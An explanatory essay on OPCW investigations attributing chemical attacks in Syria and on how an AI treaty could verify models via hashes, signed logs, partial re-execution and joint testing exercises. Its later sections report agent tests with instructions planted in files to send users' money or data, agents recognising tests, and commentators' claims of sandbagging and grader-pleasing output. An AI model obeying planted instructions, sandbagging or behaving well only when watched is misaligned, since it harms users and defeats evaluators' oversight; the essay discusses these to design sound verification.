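The IIT's fifth report, on the chlorine attack at Kafr Zeita, north of Hama, sets out each of these steps. According to the OPCW, a cylinder hit the top of a cave system about 300 metres from a hospital on the evening of 1 October 2016. The gas injured 35 named people and killed nobody. The FFM obtained the cylinder in April 2017 and the OPCW then kept it on its own premises, so the IIT could sample and measure it. This was impossible with the cylinders from Douma, which had been lost.

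The dents implied an impact at about 120 m/s, too fast for a cylinder pushed off nearby high ground. The cylinder in its metal cradle was also too large to fire from an improvised cannon. The IIT thought the cradle too flimsy to hang under a wing, and a plane would have had to fly very slowly and no higher than 150 m to leave the same dents. The remaining explanation was that a helicopter crew had pushed the cylinder out of the back, which fitted the accounts of 22 witnesses. The IIT concluded that the helicopter was an Mi-8/17 transport.

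The IIT then looked for the base among the thirteen airfields within range. It ruled out six because opposition forces held them and it knew of no opposition group that flew crewed aircraft. It also ruled out Aleppo's airport, which was too close to the front line. Satellite images showed Mi-8/17 helicopters at four of the remaining six. Witnesses, including at least five spotters (people who watched for aircraft in order to warn others), pointed to one of these four, Hama.

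Russia flew the same type of helicopter in Syria, and the IIT found that only the Syrian and Russian air forces controlled the sky over Kafr Zeita. The IIT says it obtained no information pointing to any operator other than Syria. That alone would be a weak reason to exclude Russia, so the attribution depends heavily on the evidence that the helicopter came from Hama, where the Mi-8/17s belonged to a Syrian squadron.

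In September 2025 Syria's new authorities gave the IIT flight records for Hama on the day of the attack. The records, from the first Syrian archive the IIT consulted, do not confirm its account, because they show no Mi-8/17 taking off at the right time. The IIT deserves credit for publishing this result. Experts told it that the air force might well have left a chemical mission out of its official records. If the air force always did so, the missing entry is not evidence either way. But suppose it recorded half of these missions and all its other flights. The entry would then be half as likely to be missing if the flight took place as if it did not, so the odds that a helicopter took off from Hama should fall by half.

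The evidence about command comes from documents, witnesses and news footage. The IIT found that the air force had put several of the Hama helicopters under the control of the Tiger Forces, which it also named in connection with the Douma attack. At that stage of the war, the General Command had given field commanders the authority to use chlorine. The head of Air Force Intelligence passed their requests to the units that arranged for the munitions to be delivered and loaded. On the day of the attack, state media filmed him with the army's chief of staff and other senior officers on a mountain overlooking the front. State media also reported a meeting there on 25 March 2017, the day a helicopter from Hama dropped chlorine on a hospital in nearby Ltamenah. These meetings show that senior officers were close to the fighting, but not that they discussed chlorine.

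The IIT also relied on the weapon's design. As far as it knows, Kafr Zeita was the first attack to use a chlorine cylinder in a cradle with three tail fins, and Syrian forces used the design repeatedly afterwards. The IIT argues that people staging an attack would have copied a weapon that the world already associated with the government. This is a good argument against staging, but it is partly circular as evidence of who dropped the cylinder, because the IIT links the design to Syria through its own earlier attributions.

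### The sarin at Khan Shaykhun

Chlorine is an industrial product with many suppliers, so chemical analysis provides little evidence of who used it. Sarin can provide more because impurities from its ingredients and by-products of the production method can survive in the samples.

The JIM used this to investigate the sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. Syria had handed over its declared stockpile for destruction in 2014, and samples of a key ingredient were still available. Laboratories compared these samples with the chemicals from Khan Shaykhun and found the same unusual markers in both. In its report of 26 October 2017, the JIM concluded that whoever made the sarin had most likely used an ingredient from Syria's original stockpile.

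The comparison partly makes up for the broken chain of custody at Khan Shaykhun, because anyone who planted sarin in the samples would have needed sarin with the same markers as Syria's own, which is much harder to obtain than other sarin. But the match only identifies the source of an ingredient, not who released the finished weapon. Somebody could in theory have stolen the ingredient or imitated Syria's production method closely enough to leave the same traces.

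The JIM therefore also needed evidence of an air attack. It found that the crater was consistent with an aerial bomb and that Syrian aircraft had been in the area. This evidence had gaps. The flight information placed the aircraft no closer than about 5 km from the town, so the JIM relied on a weapons expert's advice that a bomb could have covered the distance. The investigators never examined the crater in person. They visited Shayrat, the airbase from which the United States said the attack had come, but Russia criticised them for taking no samples there. The JIM also reported that hospitals had recorded 57 patients as arriving before the attack, and it did not establish whether this was poor record-keeping or a sign of staging. It nevertheless wrote that it was confident Syria was responsible.

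The lack of samples from Shayrat was a real omission, because traces of sarin there would have linked the chemical to the base. But finding no traces would have proved little six months after the attack.

### The Security Council creates the JIM and fails to renew it

All 15 members of the Security Council, including Russia, voted to create the JIM on 7 August 2015. Russia therefore accepted at the time that international investigators, some of them working for the OPCW, could name the users of chemical weapons, but it has maintained that the Security Council had to give them the authority.

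The JIM examined nine attacks in its first year or so. It attributed three chlorine attacks to Syrian government forces and one mustard attack to Islamic State, and did not attribute the other five. It graded its evidence as "sufficient", "substantial" or "overwhelming", which was more informative than the IIT's fixed formula of "reasonable grounds". In October 2017 it also attributed the Khan Shaykhun attack to Syria and a mustard attack at Umm Hawsh to Islamic State.

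The first findings against Syria led to a proposal for sanctions in February 2017, which Russia and China vetoed. That autumn, Russia blocked three attempts to extend the JIM's mandate.

| Date | Proposal | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 October 2017 | Extend for a year (United States) | 11 | 2 | 2 |
| 16 November 2017 | Extend for a year (United States) | 11 | 2 | 2 |
| 17 November 2017 | Extend for 30 days (Japan) | 12 | 2 | 1 |

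Bolivia also voted against each proposal, but only Russia's vote was a veto. In October Russia said that the Council should read the Khan Shaykhun report, due two days later, before deciding whether to extend the JIM. The request was reasonable, but after the report blamed Syria, Russia called the report unprofessional and vetoed the next two proposals. A rival draft that Russia supported would have extended the JIM but required it to reopen the Khan Shaykhun case. Four members voted for that draft and seven voted against it.

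On 10 April 2018, three days after the attack on Douma, the United States proposed a new body to identify perpetrators. Twelve Security Council members voted for it, but Russia vetoed it. The FFM was about to leave for Damascus, and no international body had a mandate to identify who was responsible if it found that chemical weapons had been used.

### The Conference gives the task to the Secretariat

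Britain and its allies then took the matter to the OPCW, where Russia has no veto. They called a special session of the Conference, which voted 82 to 24 on 27 June 2018 to have the Secretariat identify the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria. The proposal needed two thirds of the votes cast and received 77%.

The decision, as the OPCW quotes it in the Douma report, is narrower than many summaries suggest. It requires the Secretariat to identify perpetrators "by identifying and reporting on all information potentially relevant to the origin" of the weapons. It also excludes cases on which the JIM had reported, so the IIT had no authority to reopen Khan Shaykhun to correct or confirm the JIM's finding.

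### Did the decision exceed the OPCW's powers?

Russia argued that the Convention had created a technical organisation to verify declarations and establish whether chemical weapons were used. In its view, assigning responsibility belongs to the Security Council, and the Conference could not add this function by majority vote because that changed the treaty without following the amendment procedure. Russia could have blocked an amendment, since a single vote against it at the amendment conference would have defeated it.

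Supporters of the decision rely mainly on Article VIII, which defines the OPCW's bodies. Paragraph 20, which the decision cites, requires the Conference to oversee the Convention's implementation, promote its object and purpose, and review compliance. The Conference cannot review whether members are complying with the ban on using chemical weapons if nobody may tell it which member used them. Under paragraph 37, the Secretariat performs functions that the Conference and the Council delegate to it. Neither paragraph reserves attribution for the Security Council.

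Part XI of the Verification Annex also supports the OPCW's authority to identify perpetrators. It requires inspectors investigating alleged use to report any information they come across that might help identify the origin of the weapons, including impurities found in laboratory analysis. The drafters of the Convention therefore expected OPCW reports to contain evidence about who carried out an attack. The 2018 decision uses similar language about origin, probably on purpose. Russia can fairly reply that a duty to report what inspectors come across is narrower than a mandate to search for the perpetrator.

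International lawyers usually judge such disputes by two principles from the case law of the International Court of Justice. In 1949 the court held that an international organisation has the powers it needs to perform its duties, even if its founding treaty does not list them. In 1996 it refused to answer the World Health Organization's question about the legality of nuclear weapons, on the ground that states give each organisation a limited field of work. The first principle favours the OPCW and the second favours Russia, but the second is less of an obstacle here because the use of chemical weapons is at the centre of the OPCW's field.

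Another judgment, in a 2014 case about Japanese whaling, helps Russia more. The court held that resolutions adopted without Japan's support could not count as an agreed interpretation of the whaling treaty. By the same reasoning, 82 votes do not prove that all members agree on what Article VIII means. But a majority can still use a power that the treaty already gives it. The legality of the decision therefore depends on whether reviewing compliance includes finding out who broke the rules, and the most natural reading is that it does.

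The decision was probably lawful for this reason, and also because the IIT only reports facts and leaves legal conclusions to the political bodies. The IIT's authority is less clear when the perpetrator is an armed group such as Islamic State, which never joined the Convention, so there is no compliance to review. In such cases, the IIT's supporters have to rely on the Conference's broader duty to promote the Convention's purpose.

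No court has settled whether the IIT is lawful. The Conference or the Council could ask the International Court of Justice for an opinion, with the General Assembly's permission, but neither appears to have done so. An opinion would not be binding, but it would make it harder for Russia to dismiss the IIT as unlawful if the judges upheld it, or for the OPCW to treat the matter as closed if they did not.

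Syria eventually dropped its objection. Fadel Abdulghany, who heads the Syrian Network for Human Rights, writes in *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights* that the new authorities recognised all the OPCW's mandates in February 2025, including the IIT's.

### Whom the IIT has named

By January 2026, the IIT had issued five reports covering seven attacks. It attributed six of the attacks to Syrian government forces and one to Islamic State.

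| Report | Attack | Chemical | Party named |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Ltamenah, 24 and 30 March 2017 | Sarin | Syrian Arab Air Force |
| April 2020 | Ltamenah, 25 March 2017 | Chlorine | Syrian Arab Air Force |
| April 2021 | Saraqib, 4 February 2018 | Chlorine | Syrian Arab Air Force, under the Tiger Forces |
| January 2023 | Douma, 7 April 2018 | Chlorine | Syrian Arab Air Force, under the Tiger Forces |
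| February 2024 | Marea, 1 September 2015 | Sulfur mustard | Islamic State |
| January 2026 | Kafr Zeita, 1 October 2016 | Chlorine | Syrian Arab Air Force, under the Tiger Forces |

The findings vary in how much detail they give. For the sarin attack of 30 March 2017, the IIT named the type of aircraft, the type of bomb, the brigade and the airbase (quoted in Al-Bab, 2020). *OPCW Confirms More Syrian Chemical Weapons Use* (Rozei, 2023) quotes an American official who counted nine attributions to Syria, four from the JIM and the first five from the IIT. Kafr Zeita brings Syria's total to ten, compared with three attributions to Islamic State.

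In the Marea case, the IIT investigated an attack by Islamic State, an enemy of the Syrian government, and reported the result. This is evidence against Russia and Syria's accusation that the team exists to blame Damascus, but one case does not prove impartiality, especially since Islamic State had no defenders at the OPCW.

For Douma, the IIT found reasonable grounds to believe that at least one Mi-8/17 helicopter of the Syrian Arab Air Force, flying from Dumayr airbase under the control of the Tiger Forces, dropped both cylinders between 19:10 and 19:40 on 7 April 2018. It attributed all 43 deaths to the cylinder at Location 2. The cylinder at Location 4 leaked slowly and mildly affected the people who first reached it. (The half hour is when the attack took place, and not when the helicopter left its base, as UN News' *'Reasonable grounds' to believe Syrian Government was behind deadly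 chlorine gas attack* has it.)

The Director-General described the finding more strongly than the report did. In *Briefing to the Members of the United Nations Security Council*, Arias (2023) said the IIT's work "proves" that nobody could have staged the attack by placing the cylinders by hand, whereas the report calls manual placement highly unlikely. He also said corroboration allowed investigators to reach "an incontestable conclusion", although the standard of reasonable grounds leaves room for doubt. Governments that distrusted the OPCW were likely to notice the difference, and several Security Council members were already objecting to the IIT head's presence at the same meeting.

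Arias was more careful about the limits of the IIT's mandate, which does not include ruling on breaches of the Convention. He told the Council that the team is not a court and that governments must decide what to do next.

### How Syria lost its rights and got them back

The first IIT report gave governments a reason to examine Syria's declaration as well as its conduct. Syria was supposed to have declared all its chemical weapons in 2013 and given them up. If its air force dropped sarin in 2017, the declaration had been incomplete or Syria had made more sarin since. The Executive Council responded in July 2020 with a 90-day ultimatum. Twenty-nine members voted for it, three voted against and nine abstained.

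Syria missed the deadline, and France proposed the suspension on behalf of 46 countries, the Oman Observer reported. On 21 April 2021, 87 members voted in favour, 85% of the votes cast, and 15 voted against, including Russia, China, Iran and Syria. The second IIT report, on Saraqib, had come out nine days earlier.

The Conference formally punished Syria for failing to complete the three measures in time, not for the attacks themselves. Abdulghany explains that the suspension rested partly on Article XII, which allows the Conference to act when a state fails to carry out measures the Council has requested. Relying on the missed deadline made the decision easier to defend, because any government could see that Syria had not complied, whatever it thought of the IIT's evidence on Ltamenah.

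While its voting rights were suspended, Syria could still attend meetings and submit documents, and it remained bound by every obligation under the Convention, including the duty to admit inspectors. L'Orient Today's *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* (2026) calls the penalty largely symbolic. It did not get Syria to cooperate while Assad was in power.

In October 2025, the Council encouraged the Conference to reconsider Syria's suspension if Syria continued to make progress. That November, the Conference passed the matter back to the Council. Its decision, the OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025), cites the new government's cooperation and states that it "does not create any precedent for the future". In July 2026, the Council adopted by consensus a proposal to reinstate Syria's rights, which Qatar drafted and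 66 other states co-sponsored, according to the Qatari Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *OPCW Executive Council Adopts Draft Decision by Qatar to Reinstate Syria's Rights* (2026).

The Council's reasons included Syria's amended declaration, its help with verification and its first steps towards destroying what remained, according to *Syria regains voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* (Taha, 2026). But Abdulghany reports that 19 of the 26 issues the Secretariat had raised about the declaration were still unresolved on 29 June 2026. Members had relied on their own judgement of Syria's progress in place of a condition that the Director-General could check.

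There was a good case for doing so. The officials who had hidden the weapons were gone, and their successors were opening sites to inspectors. Withholding the rights until Syria had resolved every issue would have penalised the new government for gaps in its predecessor's records. But the next state to face suspension will know that members can relax the terms, and the clause about precedent is unlikely to stop a future government from citing Syria's case.

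Restoring Syria's rights did not withdraw or weaken any attribution. The decisions to remove and restore those rights both depended on whether Syria cooperated, so members never had to reconsider who dropped the sarin on Ltamenah. The restoration also does not affect criminal responsibility.

### What the new authorities have disclosed

In May 2026 the OPCW announced that inspectors had found dozens of undeclared chemical bombs and rockets from Assad's time, according to Naharnet's *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026). On 15 June Syria added facilities, materials, munitions and storage sites to its declaration. In July the Council approved a plan to destroy some of the newly declared items at Al-Qutayfah, north of Damascus, including materials used to make a nerve agent. By September the OPCW had confirmed the destruction of at least 42 aerial bombs, the first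 such destruction since 2014, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026).

Syria has also handed over about 100,000 documents. The figure comes from Nidal Sheikhani, who runs a Syrian centre that documents chemical attacks, not from the OPCW. *Syria submits 100,000 documents on deposed regime's chemical program* (Jeles, 2026), an article for Syria's state news agency, reports him as saying that they cover the production, storage and transport of chemical agents, the work of research centres, and the people who gave orders to use chemical weapons. Syria has also supplied lists of witnesses whom the IIT had requested.

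The bombs and nerve-agent materials are most relevant to the sarin cases. Assad's government and Russia had argued that Syria had no chemical weapons after 2014, so it could not have carried out a sarin attack in 2017. The discoveries show that Syria's declaration was false. They also remove a difficulty in the JIM's impurity comparison, which made sense only if some of the old ingredient, or sarin made from it, had escaped destruction. They do not show that a particular bomb fell on Khan Shaykhun, but a laboratory could look for a closer link by comparing the nerve-agent materials with the samples from the town.

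The discoveries have much less to do with Douma, where investigators are arguing about industrial chlorine cylinders. A hidden sarin programme does not show who dropped the cylinders or whether anyone did. The programme damages the credibility of a government that denied having chemical weapons, but the medics' accounts of coerced testimony had already damaged it. The disclosures made public by late November 2026 do not appear to include an order, a flight record or an inventory of cylinders for the Douma attack.

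The Kafr Zeita report has mixed implications for Douma. It is another case in which the IIT linked a finned chlorine cylinder to the Tiger Forces before April 2018. But the IIT estimated that the helicopter at Kafr Zeita flew above 550 m, whereas in its account of Douma a helicopter flew at about 175 m. This makes Henderson's assumption that crews would fly at 500 m or higher look more reasonable as a description of their usual practice, although one earlier flight cannot show how low the crew at Douma flew.

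The documents need the same scrutiny as any other evidence from a party to the war. Syria's new rulers fought Assad and benefit from proof of his crimes, and outsiders do not know who handled the archives in the confusion after December 2024. The Hama flight records are mildly reassuring, since a forger would presumably have included the helicopter that is missing from them.

The most useful document for Douma would be Dumayr airbase's flight record for 7 April 2018. Observers reported five helicopters taking off from the base that evening. If the record listed those flights, the government's own evidence would confirm the observers' reports. If it omitted them, either the observers were wrong or the air force left such missions out of its records, as the experts suggested for Hama. The record might also give the helicopters' altitude or load, which the IIT has had to infer from a damaged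 roof and a dented cylinder.

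## What would be the sample, the custody record and the second laboratory for AI?

No international agreement yet sends inspectors to check AI systems, so nobody has had to defend an AI compliance finding as the OPCW has had to defend its findings on Syria. Such a finding would be a technical conclusion about whether a state or developer kept to an agreed rule on AI. The methods for producing one are mostly still proposals. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) surveys tools that could give one party more confidence that another is following the rules, usually by detecting violations. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) sets out six layers of checks on AI work that uses large numbers of chips. The layers range from security features inside the chips to programmes for whistleblowers, so that a cheat who defeats one may still be caught by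 another.

### What inspectors could collect

The evidence inspectors need depends on the rule. If states agreed to cap the computing power used to train a model, inspectors would need records of the training and of the chips. If states agreed not to release models with certain dangerous abilities, inspectors would have to test the model itself.

| Possible sample | What it could show | How it could mislead |
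|---|---|---|
| Model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) | What the model can do, if evaluators can run it | The developer hands over a weaker model |
| Training logs | How much computing power and which data went into the model | The developer leaves out part of the training |
| Chip records | Where the chips are and how hard they worked | Some chips are missing from the inventory |
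| Test transcripts | What the model did in a particular test | Another setup would have given another result |

Chips are the only physical objects on this list, so the OPCW's seals and tags would work on them with little change. But they would not stop a state from moving the chips, just as the tags on the Douma cylinders did not stop Syria from moving the cylinders.

A model's weights are the closest counterpart to a piece of concrete from a crater, and in some ways they are a much better sample. They can be copied perfectly and, unlike the chemicals in concrete, do not decay. The owner, two evaluators and an archive could each hold the whole sample, and somebody could test it again in ten years with better methods if the archive had also kept the software needed to run it. No party would have to wait six months for its share of the samples, as Syria complained it did.

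Perfect copying also creates problems that the OPCW does not have. Anyone who steals a weights file has the model, whereas a piece of concrete from Douma is worth nothing to a thief. A developer can also give inspectors one version of a model and keep running another.

### Hashes and signed logs

Ukraine supplied hashes for its video files, and a hash could also identify an AI model. SHA-256, a widely used method, produces a string of 256 bits from a file of any size. Changing one of the model's billions of numbers changes about half of those bits. Nobody has published a practical way to make a second file with the same hash.

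A developer could calculate the hash on the day training ends and deposit it with the treaty body. This gives away no secrets, because nobody can work out the weights from the hash. An inspector who receives the file months later calculates the hash again. If the two hashes match, the file has not changed since the deposit, no matter who carried it in between.

A signed log extends this to a series of events. A monitoring device or an official signs each entry with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Each entry also contains the hash of the entry before it, so if somebody alters or removes an old entry, the hash in the next one no longer matches. If the developer sends the latest hash to other governments every day, it cannot rewrite last month's entries unnoticed. The IIT had to reconstruct 107 days of custody for one piece of concrete from Douma,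 and a log like this would make such a reconstruction unnecessary.

Software companies already use these methods routinely. But the methods only protect a record after somebody has made it, a limit they share with the OPCW's custody records. If a developer logs a tenth of the computing power it used, the signature will protect a false number. If it deposits the hash of a weak model in place of the real one and later hands over the weak model, the hashes will match.

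A mismatch can also have an innocent cause. Companies often compress a model's weights so that it costs less to run, or make small updates, and either changes the hash even when the model behaves almost as before. The product also includes written instructions, tools and filters, which a company can change without touching the weights. A useful register would therefore need a hash for each component and an entry for every update.

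### Is it the model that people actually use?

Chips offer one way to connect the deposited file to the working system. A chip with the right security features can record which software and weights it loads and sign a statement about them. Some commercial AI chips can already sign statements about their own state, mainly so that customers need not trust the company that hosts their data. A government that wants to cheat is harder to defend against, because it could attack its own chips in its own laboratory for months. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) lists tamper-proof hardware that also protects private information as a task for future research.

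Inspectors could also compare behaviour by sending the same secret questions to the public service and to the deposited copy. Models pick their words partly at random, so comparing the probabilities each gives to possible next words would be better than comparing finished answers. The developer could spot the inspectors' requests and route them to the approved model, so the inspectors would have to look like ordinary customers. This could work reasonably well for a public product, but it would not reveal a model a company uses only internally.

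### Repeating part of the training

A second laboratory could check how a model was trained as well as test the finished model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* covers re-execution and deterministic replication, which mean running a computation again to see whether it gives the recorded result. Repeating the whole training of a leading model would cost about as much as the original, so inspectors would repeat randomly chosen parts of it.

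During training, the developer would save the weights at regular intervals and deposit a hash of each version. Afterwards, the inspectors would choose an interval at random, rerun the training from the weights saved at its start using the logged data, and compare the result with the weights saved at its end. The developer would have to make the entire log consistent, because it would have deposited the hashes before knowing which interval the inspectors would choose.

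If a share *f* of the intervals is false and the inspectors check *n* of them, the chance of finding at least one false interval is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. If 1% are false, 299 checks give a 95% chance of catching the developer. In a run of 100,000 equal intervals, the inspectors would repeat only 0.3% of the computing.

But the method is poor at finding small violations. If a developer used forbidden data in 10 of the 100,000 intervals, the same 299 checks would have only a 3% chance of finding any of them. So inspectors might have to repeat the most sensitive stages in full, such as the final adjustments before release.

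Rounding is another difficulty. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition affects the last digit. On an ordinary computer, 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001 if it adds the first two numbers first, and 0.6 if it adds the last two first. Training involves an enormous number of additions on many chips at once, and small differences can grow, so two honest parties may end up with slightly different weights. They can force the chips to add in a fixed order, which slows training and may require identical hardware, or they can agree on a tolerance. A tolerance leaves some room to cheat, and the parties may dispute whether a difference falls within it. The OPCW mostly avoids such disputes because its laboratories do not have to agree on amounts.

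Re-execution also cannot reveal a training run that is missing from the log. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* discusses compute accounting, which could help detect such runs. In a simple version, inspectors add up the work that all known chips could have done and ask the developer to account for it. A company with 10,000 chips has 300,000 chip-days in a 30-day month. If its logs cover 270,000, the missing 30,000 could be repairs and idle time, or a secret month-long run on 1,000 chips. The study has a section on how to deal with ambiguous findings. States would need a way to deal with them, because an unexplained gap would probably be more common than clear proof of cheating.

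### The nearest thing to a proficiency test

An international network of government AI institutes has held three joint testing exercises. Institutes from the United States, Britain and Singapore led the first in November 2024, a pilot on a single model that the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes as a proof of concept. Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second, which tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The third tested agents, AI systems that carry out tasks using tools such as email or a web browser.

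*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the third exercise in detail. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led on cyberattacks. For fraud and leaks, the institutes assembled 156 tasks and 132 simulated tools, and translated them from English into eight other languages. Some tasks openly asked the agent to do harm, for example by finding a fake passport. Others were innocent, but a file or web page the agent had to read contained an instruction to send the user's money or data to a stranger. The rest were harmless requests that could easily go wrong, such as posting a list of tweets when one contained a password.

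An agent passed if it safely completed or refused the task, depending on the type of task. The larger of the two models passed about 46% of the time on average across the languages, and the smaller one about 23%. The best pass rates in the previous exercise, which tested ordinary conversation, were about 99%, although that exercise used different models and topics. The institutes cared less about these scores than about learning how to test agents.

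The work on fraud and leaks had a serious limitation as a model for a second laboratory, because Singapore ran all the main tests itself. The other institutes then judged the transcripts, each in one to three languages. This is like one laboratory running a sample through the mass spectrometer and the others reading the printout. The other institutes could catch mistakes in interpreting the transcripts but not faults in the tests that produced them. Singapore also did only one run for each model in each language. With 156 tasks and a pass rate of 46%, chance alone gives a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way.

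There was also no one who knew the right answers beforehand, as the organisers of an OPCW test do. The institutes used human judgement as the reference, and the humans sometimes disagreed. For instance, they were unsure whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without anonymising it. When a case was unclear, some preferred to choose pass or fail, while others marked it as not applicable.

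Two other AI models graded the same transcripts. One disagreed with the humans in 15 to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23 to 41%. They were usually too lenient. In one case, the AI judge detected that the agent had started on a harmful task but still classed the result as an outright refusal. These error rates are far too high for a treaty body to rely on AI grading in a finding against a state, even if it has many thousands of transcripts to grade. Newer models may be better judges, and the institutes could check this by repeating the comparison.

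In a more encouraging variation on the exercise, South Korea's institute changed the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, in steps of 0.1 from 0 to 1. It ran the tests five times at each step and found no significant difference in safety. Two laboratories would therefore not need to agree on a temperature, at least for that model and those tasks. France tried different instructions for the AI judge, because the original ones asked it to work out the type of task, which the institutes already knew.

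The cyberattack tests were closer to the OPCW's arrangement. Three members, including the EU's AI Office, ran these tests themselves, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

A real proficiency test would need models whose contents the organisers already know. They could take several copies of one model, train a banned skill or a hidden habit into some of them, and send all the copies to the participating institutes without saying which had been altered. An institute that missed the planted skill or habit would lose marks, and one that reported it in a clean copy would fail, as an OPCW laboratory does for a false positive. The organisers could then publish each institute's grade under its name.

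It would also need rivals to take part, as they do in the OPCW's tests. Neither the United States nor China was among the nine participants in the third exercise, although most of the leading developers are based in those two countries.

### When the sample reacts to the test

Unlike a soil sample, an AI model might behave differently when it is being analysed. Seah and colleagues counted at least seven English-language cases in which an agent seemed aware that it was in a simulation. In one, the agent had to invent an identity and use it to apply for an American social security number. It did so, called the task an exercise, and advised using such simulations responsibly.

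Crude tools caused much of this. One simulated search tool for GitHub, a site where programmers share code, did not accept the site's usual commands. More realistic tools would help, but in the social security case the agent's awareness did not seem to come from the tools.

That agent may have behaved worse than it would have in reality. A treaty body would worry more about a model that behaves well only because it recognises a test. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a forum post about GPT-6 Astra, argues that OpenAI's published safety tests do not rule this out. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, warns of sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly, in the later GPT-6.2 Astra. He also thinks the model is very good at producing what an AI grader will like. These are commentators' judgements, not measurements, but they add to the case against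 leaving the grading to AI.

For a rule about dangerous abilities, a high score is much stronger evidence than a low one, because a model is very unlikely to solve a hard, unfamiliar problem by accident. A model may fail because it lacks the ability, because the evaluator set it up badly, or because it did not use the ability in the test.

### One model, 100% and 70.3%

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, March 2026) introduced a set of puzzle games of the same name. Players get no instructions and have to discover the rules and the goal by trial and error. The games test general reasoning, not anything dangerous, but suppose an agreement required extra safeguards for any model that scored 80% or more.

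*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% in the standard one. Two competent evaluators could have disagreed about whether the model passed a threshold between those scores, without either making a mistake.

In the standard setup, the model keeps only the notes it writes for itself, while in the adapted one, OpenAI's own software preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The same gap appears with other developers' models.

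| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 81.2% | 97.7% |

(The last figure comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, which does not name the setup, but it is evidently the adapted one.) A rule with a threshold of 80% would cover only Anthropic's model under the standard setup, but all four models under the adapted one. Governments negotiating such a rule would soon notice which setup favoured their own companies.

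Besides the setup, the agreement would have to specify the reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model thinks before it acts. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for six levels of effort. In the standard setup, the scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, and the model did worse at low effort than with none at all. In the adapted setup, the scores ranged only from 96.7% to 99.9%. ARC Prize also tried another setup, in which the model could write and run its own programs.

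Developers already contest these choices. In July, OpenAI objected to the official setup for GPT-5.6 Sol in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). With its own settings, OpenAI reached 38.3%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize lists 7.78% for GPT-5.6, about a fifth of OpenAI's figure. A tripling would not account for the whole gap, so the two organisations had probably used different games or other different settings as well. OpenAI wanted a higher score because it was advertising its model. Under a treaty with a ceiling, a developer would have a strong incentive to argue for the setup that made its model look weaker.

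François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, accepted general settings that all customers can use, provided the company had not developed them for the test. He was willing to let companies use different settings "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported". ARC Prize now reports both setups. Reporting both is sensible for a public ranking, but a treaty body has to decide whether a model exceeds the limit.

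If the rule is about what a model can do, the 100% score should count. Customers can use the same features, so the lower score understates what the model can do for them. The standard setup is better for comparing models on equal terms.

A second laboratory would therefore serve a different purpose in an AI treaty. The OPCW wants two laboratories to find the same chemical because it mainly fears making a false accusation. If an AI treaty required two evaluators to reach 80% in setups of their own choosing, GPT-6.2 Astra could go unflagged because one of them had used the less capable setup. The second evaluator should first repeat the first one's test exactly, with the same model version, settings, tools and budget. A similar score would confirm the finding. The evaluator should try other setups only after that, to see whether the model can score higher.

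Repeating such a test is cheap. The ARC Prize run in which GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% cost $18,817. The same moves in a game always lead to the same result, so anyone with the games and a record of the moves can confirm the score. But the record does not prove which model chose the moves, and ARC Prize cannot see the hidden reasoning that OpenAI's software preserves. A treaty body that used a developer's adapter would rely on equipment from the party under investigation, so it would need the right to inspect the adapter for hints or stored answers.

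Two evaluators can still make the same error, as two chemical laboratories can. If the answers to a test had leaked into the model's training data, both evaluators would report the same inflated score, and they would need new problems to discover the leak.

### Whose computers would run the model?

Handing over a model's weights is a much bigger step than handing over a soil sample. Leading developers treat their weights as among their most valuable secrets, and their governments may see them as a military advantage. It is hard to imagine the United States sending an American company's best model to a laboratory in Beijing, or China doing the reverse, even if the laboratory had excellent grades in proficiency tests.

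Outside evaluators often test a model through the company's online service. ARC Prize, for example, identifies a model by its name, reasoning level and token limits, and does not hash the weights. This is good enough for a public ranking, but in a dispute between states the evaluator could not show that the company had run the model it named, and the company would see every test question. The winning entries in ARC Prize's 2026 contest are easier to check because, according to Faisal, they are open source and run offline. Anyone can download one, hash it and run it again, but few governments would accept such openness for their most capable systems.

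As a compromise, the evaluators could go to the model. If they worked at the developer's site, the weights would not have to leave it, but the developer would control the computers. A jointly guarded building would be better. The developer would bring the weights, the evaluators would bring secret tests, and neither would leave with the other's material. Both sides would inspect the machines before use, cut them off from outside networks and let only an agreed summary of the results out. This would be difficult to set up, because each side would have to trust chips that the other side, or one of its allies, might have made.

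The OPCW's use of anonymous laboratories and disguised controls would also be hard to copy. A developer would insist on knowing who could access its weights, and few institutes have the staff and computers to test a leading model, so the developer's government could easily work out which laboratories to pressure. Models would also be harder to disguise than tubes of soil extract, which look much alike, because a model may give its name when asked or be recognisable by its style.

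## Which safeguards could keep AI findings from being politicised?

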